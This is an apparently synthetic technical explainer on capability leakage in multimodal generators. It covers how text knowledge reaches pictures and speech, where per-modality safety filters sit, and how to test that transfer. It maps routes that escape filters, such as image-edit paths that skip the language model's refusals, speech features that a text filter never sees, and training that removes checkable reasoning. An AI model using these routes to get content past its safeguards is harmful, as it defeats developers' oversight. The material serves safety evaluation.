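# Capability leakage across modalities and the limits of per-modality safety filters

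## How multimodal generators and their safety filters work

A multimodal generator is an AI model that produces more than one kind of content, or modality, such as text, images, speech, music or video. Because one model handles several modalities, something it learned from text can later appear in a picture or a sound. Cross-modal transfer is any change in performance in one modality that results from learning in another, whether intended or not. Capability leakage is the troublesome form of this transfer, in which knowledge or skill acquired in one modality becomes usable in the output of another, where the developer may not have expected it or checked for it.

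A harmless example is a request for a picture of "a flower commonly gifted on Mother's Day", which does not name the flower. *Does Understanding Inform Generation in Unified Multimodal Models?* (Niu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to show that a model must work out "carnation" from its general knowledge and then pass that idea to the part that draws. Models often fail at this. *WISE* (Niu, Ning and colleagues, 2025) tested twenty image generators on 1,000 indirect prompts and lists generic flowers in place of a carnation among the typical failures. When the prompts included the answer, scores rose for nearly every model. On cultural questions like this one, the image model Qwen-Image went from 0.62 to 0.91 out of 1. Much of the difficulty therefore lies in getting from the clue to the word, which is harder than drawing the carnation.

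A picture of a carnation is harmless, but the same process of turning a clue into a word and then a picture can reveal other facts, including ones the developer has trained the model not to write down.

### From a prompt to a picture or a voice

A language model works on numbers, so the text has to become numbers first. Software cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. For each token the model looks up an embedding, a list of numbers that training has adjusted until tokens with similar uses have similar lists. The model then predicts the next token from all the earlier ones, appends it, and predicts again. This is autoregressive generation. The probability of a sequence of n tokens is a product of such predictions:

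p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Training raises that probability for the sequences in the training data.

Pictures and sound enter through an encoder, a network that turns pixels or a waveform into embeddings. In the usual design, a connector then converts the encoder's output into a form that the language model can process alongside text (see the survey *Unified Multimodal Understanding and Generation Models*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). This language model, called the language backbone, stores most of what the system has learned from text in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

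That takes care of input. To produce a picture, many systems use diffusion. Training begins with a real picture x₀ and mixes random noise ε into it:

xₜ = αₜx₀ + σₜε

Here t runs from 0, the clean picture, to 1, pure noise, and the factors αₜ and σₜ set how much of each is in the mixture. A network guesses the noise from the noisy picture, and training penalises the squared difference between its guess, ε̂(xₜ, t, c), and the noise that was added. To generate a new picture, the system starts from pure noise and removes a little of it at each step until a picture is left. *OPSD-Erase* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) treats this repeated update as what a safeguard ultimately has to change, since it is what runs when someone uses the model.

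The conditioning signal, c, is the set of internal numbers that the language part passes to the image or sound generator to specify what to produce. Without c, the network would turn noise into an arbitrary but plausible picture. In a generator built this way, everything the text side contributes to the picture comes through c, including anything it has inferred. For example, c can encode "carnation" even if the word never appeared in the prompt.

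Other generators make images roughly the way a language model makes sentences. An encoder compresses the image and replaces each part of the compressed version with the nearest entry in a learned codebook, producing a sequence of image tokens. The model predicts such tokens in order, and a decoder turns them into pixels. Speech can work the same way. An audio codec converts each short slice of sound into one or more codebook entries, the model predicts these speech tokens, and the codec's decoder rebuilds the waveform. Depending on the codec, speech tokens can carry the speaker's voice and intonation as well as the words. A transcript keeps only the words, so a filter that checks only the transcript misses anything conveyed by voice or intonation.

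These parts fit together in two broad ways. A text-to-image pipeline joins a text encoder to an image generator. The encoder, often CLIP, a model trained on pictures paired with their captions, turns the prompt into embeddings that the generator uses to produce an image. Such a pipeline cannot hold a conversation, and if its encoder was trained only on captioned images, any link it makes between Mother's Day and carnations must come from the captions. A unified multimodal model understands and generates more than one modality, usually text and images. Its backbone may well be able to answer the question about the flower in words, and the same backbone also helps generate the image. Some designs join language and image generation loosely, with a language model that passes its final hidden states to a separate diffusion generator, while the most tightly joined use one transformer to predict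 both text and image tokens.

Combining understanding and generation in one model does not guarantee that they connect. On WISE, the unified model Janus-Pro-7B scored 0.35 overall, while FLUX.1-dev, a dedicated text-to-image model, scored 0.50. According to *DiFuse* (2026), unified models commonly condition generation on understanding but rarely use the generator's intermediate representations to help with understanding. A tester therefore cannot assume that a model can describe in words everything it can draw. When a model cannot describe something it can draw accurately, the failure is called modal aphasia.

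### Four places for a safeguard

To keep some content out of a model's output, a developer can act on the training data, the model's weights, the incoming request or the finished output. Most do several at once. The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) calls this strategy defence-in-depth, in which developers combine safeguards so that the failure of any one does less damage.

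Many of these safeguards are per-modality filters, such as text classifiers or image classifiers, which judge one modality alone. A joint filter judges all parts of a request or output together. To see the limits of per-modality filters, suppose a developer wants a model that never produces a carnation.

The developer could start by filtering the training data. A text filter can delete every sentence that mentions carnations but leave photographs of them, some captioned only "flowers for Mum", while an image filter can delete the photographs but leave the botany books. Neither filter can be used to predict what the model will later infer by combining the remaining material. In datasets as large as modern ones, filters also commonly miss material they are meant to remove, and some of these misses are serious. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, cites Thiel's discovery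 of sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, a public collection of billions of images with captions.

Developers can also change a model's weights. Unlearning is training meant to remove particular knowledge or behaviour from an existing model, and refusal training teaches a model to decline harmful requests. Neither method inspects anything while the model runs. Their coverage depends on the training examples and on how far the model generalises from them. If every example pairs a written request with a written refusal, the training does not directly address what the image generator should do. Training on pictures also has gaps. *Disciplined Diffusion* (2026) describes cases in which a model trained to forget churches stopped drawing the steeples but still drew the rest of the building, which remained recognisable.

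The third place is the incoming request, where the Mother's Day prompt shows the problem most plainly. A text filter that looks for the word "carnation" passes the prompt because the word is not there, and the model supplies it after the check. Better filters than a word list exist. Some score the prompt's embeddings, and a classifier built on a strong language model could make the same inference as the generator. But a filter that gets only the prompt has no access to an attached picture or to the conditioning signal that the backbone eventually sends. If the model uses reasoning before generation, it writes out what it knows or infers before it produces the image or sound. "Carnation" then appears as text, and a text filter could catch it there if the developer applies the filter to the reasoning as well as the prompt.

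An image classifier that checks the finished output works from the pixels, so it can recognise a carnation however the request was worded. But it recognises only what its makers trained it to recognise. A classifier built to find nudity and blood has no category for a labelled diagram of how to grow carnations, even though the diagram holds the same information as a page of text. It also has no access to the request, so it cannot use the user's stated purpose to interpret an ambiguous picture. Filters for sound and video may receive less information than the user does. OpenAI says the safety models for its video generator, Sora 2, check output video frames and audio transcripts, among other things, and a transcript does not record whose voice is speaking.

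Checks on the prompt and on the finished image are the most common defences in deployed products, according to *Disciplined Diffusion*. When a company publishes a model's weights, anyone can run the generator without these checks, as Zheng and colleagues point out. A per-modality filter may therefore be a serious obstacle in a hosted service but not in a downloaded copy. The only safeguards left in the copy are whatever the developer did to the data and the weights, and someone who retrains the model can in principle bring an erased concept back.

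At the request stage, even good separate filters can miss harm because a harmless instruction and a harmless picture can combine into a harmful request. A filter that receives only one part cannot evaluate how the two relate. *UniSAFE* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark built around such combinations and argues that single-modality filters often miss them. This is the main argument for joint filters. OpenAI already does some joint checking, and its *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* mentions combined analysis of input images and prompts alongside separate blocking of inputs and outputs.

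### Knowledge can cross without its safeguards

Whether a model's knowledge transfers from text to other outputs and whether its safeguards transfer too are separate questions. A model that can draw what it has read about might refuse to draw content it would refuse to write, or it might draw that content anyway.

| | Safeguard works for pictures too | Safeguard works for text only |
|---|---|---|
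| **Text knowledge reaches pictures** | The model could draw the harmful thing, but a refusal or filter stops it | Dangerous: the model withholds the content in words and supplies it in a picture |
| **Text knowledge does not reach pictures** | Little to leak; the safeguard may still block harmless requests | No leak for now, but nothing in place if transfer improves |

Only the top right cell is dangerous today. The bottom right cell is a concern over time, because models there are limited only by their lack of capability. A new version with a better connection between backbone and generator, or just a setting that turns on reasoning before generation, could move a model up a row without any change to its safeguards.

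OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) reports that a bioweapons expert reviewed test images from the model and judged a limited number accurate enough to potentially help a novice with harmful tasks. OpenAI already had a biological-risk policy, and it wrote a new version specific to images. The card does not establish that the older safeguards would have let those images through, but it does show that OpenAI was unwilling to rely on them.

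Broader evidence also suggests that safeguards are weaker for pictures than for text. Of the fifteen models that Lee and colleagues tested, twelve could handle both plain requests for text and plain requests for pictures. Eleven of those twelve violated policy more often when asked for pictures. For GPT-5, the rates were 26.4% for pictures and 6.2% for text. But Lee and colleagues built the two sets of requests from separate lists of harmful targets, with different categories, so the requests themselves may account for some of the gap.

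A low rate of harmful pictures is also ambiguous, because the model may be either refusing to draw them or unable to. *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (Leng, Chu and colleagues, 2026) found that, with external filters switched off, models that understood prompts better made more unsafe images. This was partly because weaker models turned complicated prompts into garbled pictures, which the classifier marked as safe. Those weaker models belonged in the bottom row of the table, but their results were counted as if they belonged on the left.

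A model can fail to draw the right image for different reasons. In their work on unified models, Niu and colleagues distinguish three: the model lacks the fact, it has the facts but cannot reason its way to the answer, or its language part has the answer but its generator cannot use it. Only the last is a failure of transfer. A tester who asks for the Mother's Day flower and gets a daisy cannot yet tell which failure occurred, so a sensible next step is to ask the same question in words.

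An examination of a particular model therefore naturally starts with tracing what each part of the model passes to the others, and in what form. The next step is to test for transfer, preferably with harmless material. One way to do this is knowledge injection, which is fine-tuning on invented facts. If a made-up fact later turns up in a picture, it can only have come from that training, barring a lucky guess. Sound and video need their own tests, as does whether the model's written answers accurately describe what it can draw. OpenAI has tried a more direct method with ChatGPT Images 2.5, in which the model writes its answers to existing text-based capability tests inside an image and graders mark the final answer.

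After testing transfer, the tester removes knowledge through one modality and checks whether it has gone from the others. The tester then tests refusals, and finally the filters, first separately and then against a filter that reads all the modalities together. At these later stages it helps to record which safeguard acted. Lee and colleagues did this for commercial models by counting refusals from the surrounding system separately from refusals by the model itself, so a developer can tell whether the protection would survive a change of filter. The filters come last, although starting with them would be quicker, because a clean result would mean very little without the earlier tests. The tester could not say whether the filter had stopped the picture or the model had never been able to draw it.

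## Tracing the routes from text knowledge to pictures and sound

A model can get from the Mother's Day prompt to a picture of a carnation in several ways. Designs differ in what the language part passes to the generator, how much information is lost in the process, and whether the word "carnation" ever appears as text that a filter could check. A tester needs to know which design is in use because a failed drawing indicates a different fault in each. Many systems also have more than one route available at once.

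### A text encoder feeding a generator

In a text-to-image pipeline, the generator uses the encoder's embeddings at every denoising step through attention, an operation in which each position in a transformer receives a weighted mix of information from other positions. In cross-attention, a common arrangement, information flows from the text to the image positions but not back. *Mamoda2.5* (2026), which presents a model for images and video, describes an alternative that joins text and image tokens in one sequence, so that each can influence the other at every layer.

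Information that the encoder doesn't represent can't reach the generator, and this can include spelling. An encoder whose tokens are words or pieces of words doesn't directly record their letters, so the generator may draw a carnation well but garble its label. Mamoda2.5 therefore adds a second encoder, ByT5, which reads the prompt's raw bytes and gives the generator character-level information. This matters for leakage because a diagram with legible labels can convey far more information than one without.

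The generator also has its own knowledge. According to the *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025), the developers kept original web captions in the training data partly because they include names of plants and cartoon characters that machine-written captions often lack. So even when a language model is attached, a correct picture of a well-known fact doesn't show whether the language model or the generator supplied the fact.

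### Learned queries that summarise the language model

Replacing the text encoder with a full language model makes much more text knowledge available to the generator, but the system still needs a way to extract it. *BLIP3-o* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses learned queries, which are extra input vectors that start out random and that training adjusts until they pick up what the generator needs. The system appends the queries Q to the prompt's embeddings C and runs the combined sequence [C; Q] through the language model. The queries gather information from the prompt by attention, and their final values become the conditioning signal. A diffusion transformer turns this signal into image features, 64 vectors per image at any resolution, and a second diffusion stage converts the features into pixels. In the larger version, training leaves the weights of the language model, Qwen2.5-VL, unchanged.

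Chen and colleagues compared two training objectives, and the choice affects how to test the model. One matches the real image's features X directly by minimising ‖X − WQ‖², where W is a learned matrix that brings Q to the right size. A model trained this way draws almost the same picture every time it gets the same prompt. The other objective is flow matching, in which the diffusion transformer learns the direction from random noise X₀ to the real features X₁, with Q as its condition:

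Xₜ = tX₁ + (1 − t)X₀

loss = average of ‖v(Xₜ, Q, t) − (X₁ − X₀)‖²

Here t runs from 0 (noise) to 1 (finished features), and v is the direction the network predicts. Because BLIP3-o uses flow matching, its pictures vary from run to run. A fact may appear in only some of them, so one picture per prompt is too few to test for it.

Deng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Emerging Properties in Unified Multimodal Pretraining* that compressing a language model's whole context into a small set of vectors, such as a fixed number of queries, risks substantial information loss, especially when the context is long. But the queries seem to do more than compress the context. Niu and colleagues injected facts about invented characters into BLIP3-o, asked it to draw one character's favourite fruit, and decoded the hidden state of each query into words. Words for the character's other attributes, such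 as "kid" or "male", were prominent in the middle queries. Words for the correct answer, strawberries, grew more probable through the later queries and peaked at the last. Niu and colleagues interpret this as implicit step-by-step reasoning. The decoding shows that the fact reached the hand-off to the generator, but not whether the generator uses it.

### Handing over the last hidden states

Qwen-Image uses the language model's own hidden states instead of queries. These are the lists of numbers that each layer computes for each token. The system first wraps the user's prompt in a fixed instruction to describe the colours, quantities, shapes and spatial relationships in the image. A frozen Qwen2.5-VL with 7 billion parameters processes the wrapped prompt in a single pass, and the hidden states from its last layer go to a diffusion transformer with 20 billion parameters. The signal is an M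 × d table for M tokens and d numbers per token, so it grows with the length of the prompt. The *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes the same design with a newer frozen model, Qwen3-VL.

The single pass stops where the model's reply would begin, so it excludes anything the model could work out only by writing several sentences. "Carnation" can cross only if the model's states already encode it when the model finishes processing the question.

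The generator does not receive the states of the earlier layers either. *Analysis-by-Proxy* (2026) reports that in the editing version of Qwen-Image, only the last of the language model's 28 layers feeds the generator. *Beyond Text Prompts* (2026) reports that earlier layers do not work as a substitute in Qwen-Image, and that the video generator HunyuanVideo-1.5 uses the third-from-last layer. Finding a fact in layer 15 therefore shows that the language model holds it, but testing whether the fact reaches the generator requires a measurement at the layer the generator uses.

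Image editing opens another path. Qwen-Image sends the source picture through Qwen2.5-VL to capture its meaning and separately through a variational autoencoder (VAE), a network that compresses pictures while keeping fine detail. Both results go to the generator, but the VAE's output never passes through the language model, so any refusals the language model has learned do not act on it.

### One transformer for text and images

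Deng and colleagues built BAGEL to avoid a narrow hand-off. It has two full copies of a language model's layers, one for text and image understanding and one for image generation, and tokens from both attend to each other at every layer. When the model generates an image, each image position can use the hidden states of all the preceding text, and images from earlier in the conversation are also available. Deng and colleagues call this interaction lossless, but it requires much more training compute than a separate generator does.

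*Janus-Pro* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) goes further and uses the same layers for text and image tokens. The model has separate encoders for understanding and generating pictures, and a separate output layer for image tokens, but a single autoregressive transformer in between. The main loss of information comes after the knowledge has crossed from text to images. The model draws at 384 × 384 pixels, with one token for each 16 × 16 block. Each of the 576 tokens comes from a codebook of 16,384 entries, so the whole picture is encoded in about one kilobyte. Fine print on a diagram is unlikely to be legible, even if the transformer represents the words correctly.

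On WISE, the benchmark of indirect prompts, models with more open channels did not show more knowledge. BLIP3-o, with its supposed bottleneck, scored 0.62, while BAGEL scored 0.52 and Janus-Pro 0.35. The models also differ in size, training data and backbone, so this is a poor test of architecture by itself, but the scores still give testers a reason not to rank leakage risk by architecture diagram.

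### Writing the answer out first

BAGEL can also reason in writing before it generates an image. Deng and colleagues trained it on 500,000 examples that include a written reasoning step. Switching that step on raised its WISE score from 0.52 to 0.70 overall, and from 0.44 to 0.76 on cultural questions. In one example, a user asks for a statue surrounded by the national flower of the country that invented sushi. The model writes that the scene needs cherry blossoms, then draws them. The weights were the same in both conditions, so the model already had much of the knowledge that would have seemed absent in a test with reasoning switched off.

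Prompt rewriting has a similar effect, but the knowledge comes from a separate language model that expands the user's request before passing it to the image model. The rewriter's knowledge therefore reaches the picture even if the image model has none of it, and a tester who examines only the image model will miss this. However, this route is the easiest to filter because the rewriter passes only ordinary text to the image model.

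When the reasoning happens inside the model, the written text may be only part of what reaches the generator. *Beyond Text Prompts* describes a system that takes a picture of a page as its prompt, reasons about it in writing, and passes the hidden states of both the page and the written tokens to the generator. The generator attended mostly to the states from the page, so a filter that checked only the written reasoning would have missed most of what the generator used.

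### Does training on text improve drawing?

Each of these designs assumes that text knowledge is useful to an image generator. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining*, an August 2026 study from Meta, tested this by training unified models from scratch, most of them with a 1.5-billion-parameter backbone. The researchers kept vision data at 50 billion tokens and added up to 200 billion tokens of web text, raising language from 0 to 80% of the mix. As the share of text grew, pictures matched their prompts better and the diffusion loss, the model's error in removing noise, fell. The loss fell even when the model generated images without a prompt, so better reading of prompts cannot fully explain the improvement.

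The reverse did not hold. When the researchers fixed the text at 50 billion tokens and added up to 200 billion tokens of image-generation data, language scores fluctuated slightly with no clear trend. This partly answers the objection that the first result might reflect longer training, since the runs with more text trained on up to five times as many tokens in total. Adding image data also made the runs longer, but language scores did not improve.

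But a model can get better at drawing without gaining knowledge. In another experiment, the researchers trained models on equal amounts of text and images and varied the kind of text. Text with no facts in it, whose "words" were single letters repeated a few times, reduced the image loss more than real web text did. Some of the benefit must therefore come from something more general than knowledge, and a lower image loss is not evidence that any particular fact has transferred. When the same team withheld individual concepts from one part of the training, whether they transferred depended on the concept.

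The Meta researchers also looked for where in the network the two modalities help or hinder each other. A transformer layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token on its own. The modalities can share either part or have separate copies of it. The team compared each arrangement with models trained on text alone or images alone, using deliberately simple data for the other modality. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so a negative number in either column is an improvement.

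| Parts with separate copies for text and images | Change in text perplexity | Change in image loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | +0.272 | +0.0537 |
| Feed-forward layers | −0.211 | −0.0168 |
| Feed-forward layers and attention | −0.045 | −0.0064 |
| Everything, including the final normalisation | about 0 | about 0 |

Sharing all the weights made both modalities worse, and separating only the feed-forward layers helped both. Most of that benefit disappeared when attention was separated too. But text and image tokens could then no longer attend to each other, so the experiment does not show whether shared attention weights matter or just access to the other modality's tokens. BAGEL's results suggest that access is what matters, because duplicating all the weights worked better than duplicating only the feed-forward layers when tokens could still attend across modalities. Anyone tracing routes therefore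 needs to know whether image tokens can attend to text tokens, and in which layers.

Meta checked these results on models with 13.5 billion parameters, 1.5 billion of them active per token, trained on 2 trillion tokens. One model's training data was 70% text, 25% image understanding and 5% image generation. Another's was 50%, 25% and 25%. The first scored higher on language (54.3% against 52.9%) and slightly higher on GenEval, a test of whether pictures contain the right objects and attributes (0.482 against 0.467), with a fifth of the image-generation data. Its diffusion loss was slightly worse (0.272 against 0.261). The split design also beat a fully shared one by small margins, but this was a looser test than the one in the table, because these larger models assigned most of their feed-forward capacity dynamically and reserved only a small part for one modality. All the runs used the same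 random seed, so there is no way to tell how much of these small differences is due to chance. The 5% result matters most for leakage, because it means developers should not assume that a text-heavy model with a modest amount of image training will draw too poorly to worry about.

### Speech through an internal text stream

Many speech generators are designed to produce text as an intermediate step. *Distilling Text LMs into Speech-to-Speech LMs by Matching Internal Text Predictions* (2026) groups several of them under the name "inner monologue", because text prediction precedes and guides the speech. The simplest, Spectron, transcribes the spoken prompt, continues it in text and then speaks the continuation. Others overlap these stages. The survey *On The Landscape of Spoken Language Models* (2025) describes models such as Mini-Omni that produce text and speech in parallel channels, with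 the speech slightly delayed.

Moshi, a model that can listen and talk at the same time, works in steps of 80 milliseconds. *RetroThinker* (2026) explains that one transformer takes in the user's audio, Moshi's own audio and its text so far, and predicts the next text token. A second transformer uses the first one's output to predict eight audio tokens. One second of speech has 12.5 such steps but only three or four text tokens, so Moshi fills the gaps with padding to keep each word aligned with its sound. *FLM-Audio* (2025) points out that breaking sentences up this way weakens the language model. FLM-Audio keeps sentences whole and lets the text run ahead of the voice. This should also help a text filter, because it would have the full sentence before the voice finishes it.

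Qwen's speech models divide the work between a Thinker, which writes the reply, and a Talker, which speaks it. In Qwen2.5-Omni, the Talker receives both the Thinker's text and its hidden states. The *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* (2025) describes a Talker that no longer receives the Thinker's internal representations of text, so a developer can filter the written reply, and replace it if necessary, before the Talker speaks it. The Talker still receives audio and visual features from the Thinker, along with the conversation history. A text filter can therefore stop a forbidden sentence in the written reply, but it can't block information that reaches the Talker through those features.

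Written reasoning works for speech too. *Mini-Omni-Reasoner* (2025) describes two versions, one in which the model speaks its reasoning aloud and one in which it stays silent until the answer begins. A transcript of the silent version's audio doesn't include the reasoning, so a developer who wants to filter the reasoning must do it inside the system.

### Speech models that work in text without writing it

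Some speech models have no separate text stream when they speak. Their developers train them on sequences that switch between written words and speech tokens, a method called interleaving, and at run time the models can take in speech and continue in speech. Sternberg, Maimon and Adi (2026), in *Interleaved Speech Language Models Latently Work In Text*, asked whether such models still pass through text internally. They used three methods to decode hidden states. The logit lens takes the state h from a middle layer and treats it as if it came from the last one:

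p = softmax(W · Norm(h))

W is the matrix the model normally uses to choose its next token, and p gives a probability for every text and speech token in the vocabulary. The latent lens compares h with the states the same model produces for written words and finds the closest match. A linear probe is a small classifier the researchers train to predict the word from h.

In one model based on Llama 3.2, which had never been trained in transcription, the first layers favoured speech tokens, layers 2 to 25 favoured text tokens, and the last few favoured speech tokens again. On 282 short spoken prompts, the word being spoken was among the ten most likely candidates about 62% of the time with the logit lens, 69% with the latent lens and over 80% with the probe. The scoring was generous, since a word counted if it appeared at any layer and at any moment while it was being spoken. But control words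 of similar frequency scored much lower under the same rules, and the pattern also appeared in 2,100 recordings of natural speech.

The hidden states contained answers as well as a transcript. For the spoken prompt "The capital of the United Kingdom is", "London" could be decoded from them although no one had said it. Across the dataset, the logit lens ranked the correct answer in its top ten in 42% of cases. This is the speech counterpart of the carnation example, with an unspoken answer represented inside the model in a form close to text.

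The effect depended on training. Versions of the model that started from a pretrained text model and trained on one third or two thirds interleaved data reached about 49% with the logit lens. The figure fell to 4% without interleaving and 2% without text pretraining. It also fell to 3% when five sixths of the data was interleaved. A developer's description of the training data can therefore give a tester some indication of whether the route is likely to exist.

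Sternberg and colleagues then compared models on spoken facts, checking whether each gave a true statement a higher probability than a false one. Models with more decodable text did better, with a rank correlation of 0.70 for the current word and 0.65 for the next word. But they did not test whether changing the hidden text changed the answers, and better training might simply improve both measures. Even models that work in text still do worse on spoken input than on the same words in writing.

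This route is harder to filter than the others. The answer may exist in text-like form inside the model before any sound comes out, but no text stream contains it. Only someone with access to the weights could decode it, and the methods above miss many words, so in practice the filter has to work on the audio.

### Listing the routes in a given system

The easiest way to list the routes is to start from each output and work backwards. An evaluator finds the component that produces the picture or sound, lists everything it receives, and repeats this for the components that produce those inputs until every chain ends at the user's request or at a set of trained weights. For each link, the evaluator records its form (plain text, queries, hidden states or codebook tokens), whether its size is fixed, whether readable text exists at that point, and which filter, if any, covers it. Links with neither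 readable text nor a filter are the ones to test first.

In Qwen-Image's editing mode, the generator receives the VAE's encoding of the source picture and the last-layer states of the language model, which has processed both the prompt and the picture. Neither input is readable text, so a text filter can act only on the user's words, or on a rewritten prompt if the service puts a rewriter in front. The generator's own training on captions is another route, because it can produce the same pictures as a link between components.

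The list should also cover settings, because turning on reasoning, allowing image uploads or keeping earlier images in the conversation can each open a route that the default settings lack.

Outsiders, even specialists, have to guess which routes closed products use. Chen and colleagues based the design of BLIP3-o partly on the belief that GPT-4o's image generator combines an autoregressive model with a diffusion model. OpenAI had not published the design, so they relied on hints and other people's hypotheses. A product's behaviour can narrow the possibilities. If the service displays a rewritten prompt, or if indirect prompts succeed only with reasoning switched on, some information is reaching the generator as text. If an edited photograph keeps the exact grain of a tabletop, the image generator has probably received something more detailed than a verbal description. If a spoken reply reflects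 the mood of the user's voice when the words are neutral, the speech generator has received more than a transcript.

Other differences are hard to detect from outside. Learned queries and last-layer states can produce the same pictures, and near-identical images on repeated runs may come from the training objective or from a fixed random seed. An outsider who can't tell which applies should write "unknown" and keep the route on the list as possibly open. Recording the date and model version also helps, because a developer can replace the language model behind the generator without changing anything the user sees.

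## Testing whether text knowledge appears in pictures

A connection between a model's language component and its image generator shows only that knowledge could pass from one to the other. A tester can check whether it does by training the model on a new fact using only text, then requesting a picture that depends on that fact. For example, the training text might say that the usual flower for Mother's Day is the thistle. If the model then draws thistles when asked for "a flower commonly gifted on Mother's Day", the fact has almost certainly passed from text to images, because ordinary photographs and captions don't link thistles with Mother's Day.

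### Running the test

The tester can invent a fact or alter a real one. An invented fact, such as the favourite fruit of a character who does not exist, doesn't conflict with anything the model has already learned. An altered fact like the thistle has to override an old association with carnations, so it is a harder test, and it is closer to what happens when a developer corrects a model that is already in use. In both cases, the generator must be able to draw the answer and a judge must be able to recognise it. A correct picture may also be a guess, because a model prompted for the favourite fruit of an unfamiliar character will still draw some fruit, quite possibly the right one.

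Next the tester trains the model on text only and freezes the generator's weights. In a model such as Janus-Pro, text and image tokens share the same layers, so the generator has no fully separate weights to freeze, but the training examples can still be text only. The tester can use knowledge injection, usually on question-and-answer pairs, or knowledge editing, which changes selected weights so that the model gives a new answer to a particular factual question.

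Before requesting any picture, the tester checks that the model can state the fact in text, preferably using phrasings that did not appear in training. If the model cannot state the fact, a wrong picture is not evidence about whether knowledge transfers from text to pictures.

The picture request must not give the answer away. Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026) set strict rules for this in *Do Text Edits Generalize to Visual Generation?* For example, after changing a model's answer for the colour of a tomato from red to blue, a tester could request a photo of a tomato sliced on a wooden board. The prompt may not name either colour or describe how either would look. After a judge scores the pictures, the tester repeats the requests with the model set to reason before it generates, keeping everything else unchanged.

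The same requests should also go to an untouched copy of the model to measure how often the "new" fact appears by chance. Another run should state the answer in the prompt. If the model still cannot draw a thistle when the prompt says "thistle", the problem is its drawing ability rather than transfer.

Drawing faults are common even in recent models. In *KnowVis*, a benchmark of real-world knowledge, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) rewrote 240 prompts to turn unstated facts into direct visual instructions. The share of fully correct pictures rose from 27.1% to 40.8%, so about three in five still failed even with the facts supplied. For prompts that depended on recalling an unmentioned fact, the share doubled from 33.3% to 66.7%. Yu and colleagues warn that rewriting also changes how demanding the instructions are, so the gain does not solely measure knowledge that failed to reach the picture.

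The judge makes mistakes as well. In KnowVis, the automatic judge agreed with human annotators on 94.5% of individual checks but caught only 80% of the errors that the humans had marked. Missed errors matter most when success is rare. If a fact truly appears in 5% of pictures and the judge wrongly passes 5% of the others, the recorded rate is

5% + 0.05 × 95% = 9.75%

which is nearly double the real one. Pictures from the untouched model reveal this problem, since they go through the same judge and should hardly ever pass.

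### Ten invented characters

Niu and colleagues ran such a test in November 2025 as part of a framework called UniSandbox. They invented ten characters, each with a name, sex, age group, hair colour, skin colour, favourite fruit and favourite flower. For each character, they prepared 40 text-only question-and-answer pairs and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on them. They kept a copy only if it then answered every question about the character's attributes correctly.

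Some picture requests named a character and asked for a portrait or for the character's favourite fruit or flower. In others, the model had learned about two characters, and the request described one by their attributes and asked for a portrait. A small vision-language model (Qwen2.5-VL-7B) captioned each picture in a fixed format without seeing the right answer, then compared the caption with the answer without seeing the picture. A portrait counted only if skin colour, hair colour, age group and sex all matched. Separating the two steps prevents the right answer from biasing the caption, but every captioning mistake carries over into the score.

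| Model | From name to picture | From attributes to portrait | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP3-o | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Qwen-Image | 0.13 | 0.00 | 0.08 |
| BAGEL | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.06 |
| Janus-Pro | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| BAGEL with reasoning | 0.63 | 0.15 | 0.44 |

All these models could state the facts in words, but none could draw more than a fifth of them when given only the name. When BAGEL wrote out the facts before drawing, its overall score rose from 0.06 to 0.44. The fine-tuning was the same in both conditions, so the direct requests had failed to reveal knowledge that the model could use.

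Reverse lookup stayed poor even with reasoning. Language models have a known weakness called the "reversal curse", where a model trained on "A is B" often cannot work out that "B is A". The low reverse scores may therefore reflect a failure in the language part, before anything reaches the generator. To find out, a tester would have to ask the reverse question in words too.

The test was small. The published scores are consistent with 30 forward and 20 reverse requests per model. If so, BLIP3-o led BAGEL by 8 correct pictures to 3. That is too few to rank the designs, especially since the results table has no row for untouched models and some of those pictures may be lucky guesses. The jump to 22 correct pictures with reasoning is much too large to be luck.

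A low score also understates the risk, because users can try again. If each attempt independently had a 6% chance of producing the fact, the probability of getting it at least once in ten attempts would be 1 − 0.94¹⁰, or about 46%.

UniSandbox also includes tasks that need no new training because the prompt contains the rules. For example, the letter A might represent the number 1 and 1 might represent a cat, and the model has to draw the animal that A represents. Each set of rules comes with two requests that have different answers, and the model has to get both right, so it gets no credit for always drawing a cat. BAGEL scored zero without reasoning, but with reasoning it scored 0.75, 0.57 and 0.46 on chains of one, two and three steps. These tasks measure inference rather than stored knowledge, but outsiders can run them on closed products whose weights they cannot train.

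Written reasoning at least gives a text filter something to check. That advantage may not last, because Niu and colleagues also trained BAGEL to draw without it. The model first produced pictures with reasoning and checked them itself. The researchers then discarded the failures and all the reasoning text. After training on 5,000 of the remaining pairs of requests and pictures, BAGEL drew the right number of objects for 29% of one-step sums without writing anything first, up from 7%. On the symbol tasks, training in order of difficulty raised its scores without reasoning from zero to 0.64, 0.46 and 0.27. A developer might train a model this way to make a product faster, but doing so would also remove the text in which a filter could have caught the answer.

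### Nearly three thousand altered facts

Gao and colleagues' benchmark, UniKE, is much larger and uses altered facts. It covers 2,971 edited subjects. For 964 of them, the edit changes a visible attribute (colour, material, shape, size or pattern). The other 2,007 edits change a relation, such as someone's occupation or where something is located. The researchers tested three unified models (Ovis-U1, a 4-billion-parameter BLIP3-o and OmniGen2) with three editing methods (MEMIT, PMET and AlphaEdit). Each method changed weights in five middle layers of the language model. The edits accumulated in the same model, so later ones could disturb earlier ones, as they might in a product that receives regular updates.

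The text measure is called efficacy. The model receives an unfinished statement, such as "The color of the tomato is", and passes if its most likely next token matches the first token of the new answer:

efficacy = (1/N) · Σ 1[t̂(qᵢ) = first token of yᵢ′]

Here qᵢ is the unfinished statement, t̂(qᵢ) is the model's most likely next token, yᵢ′ is the new answer, and 1[…] equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. This check is crude because a model fails if it starts its reply with "bright" before getting to "blue", and passes if it produces only the first piece of a long word.

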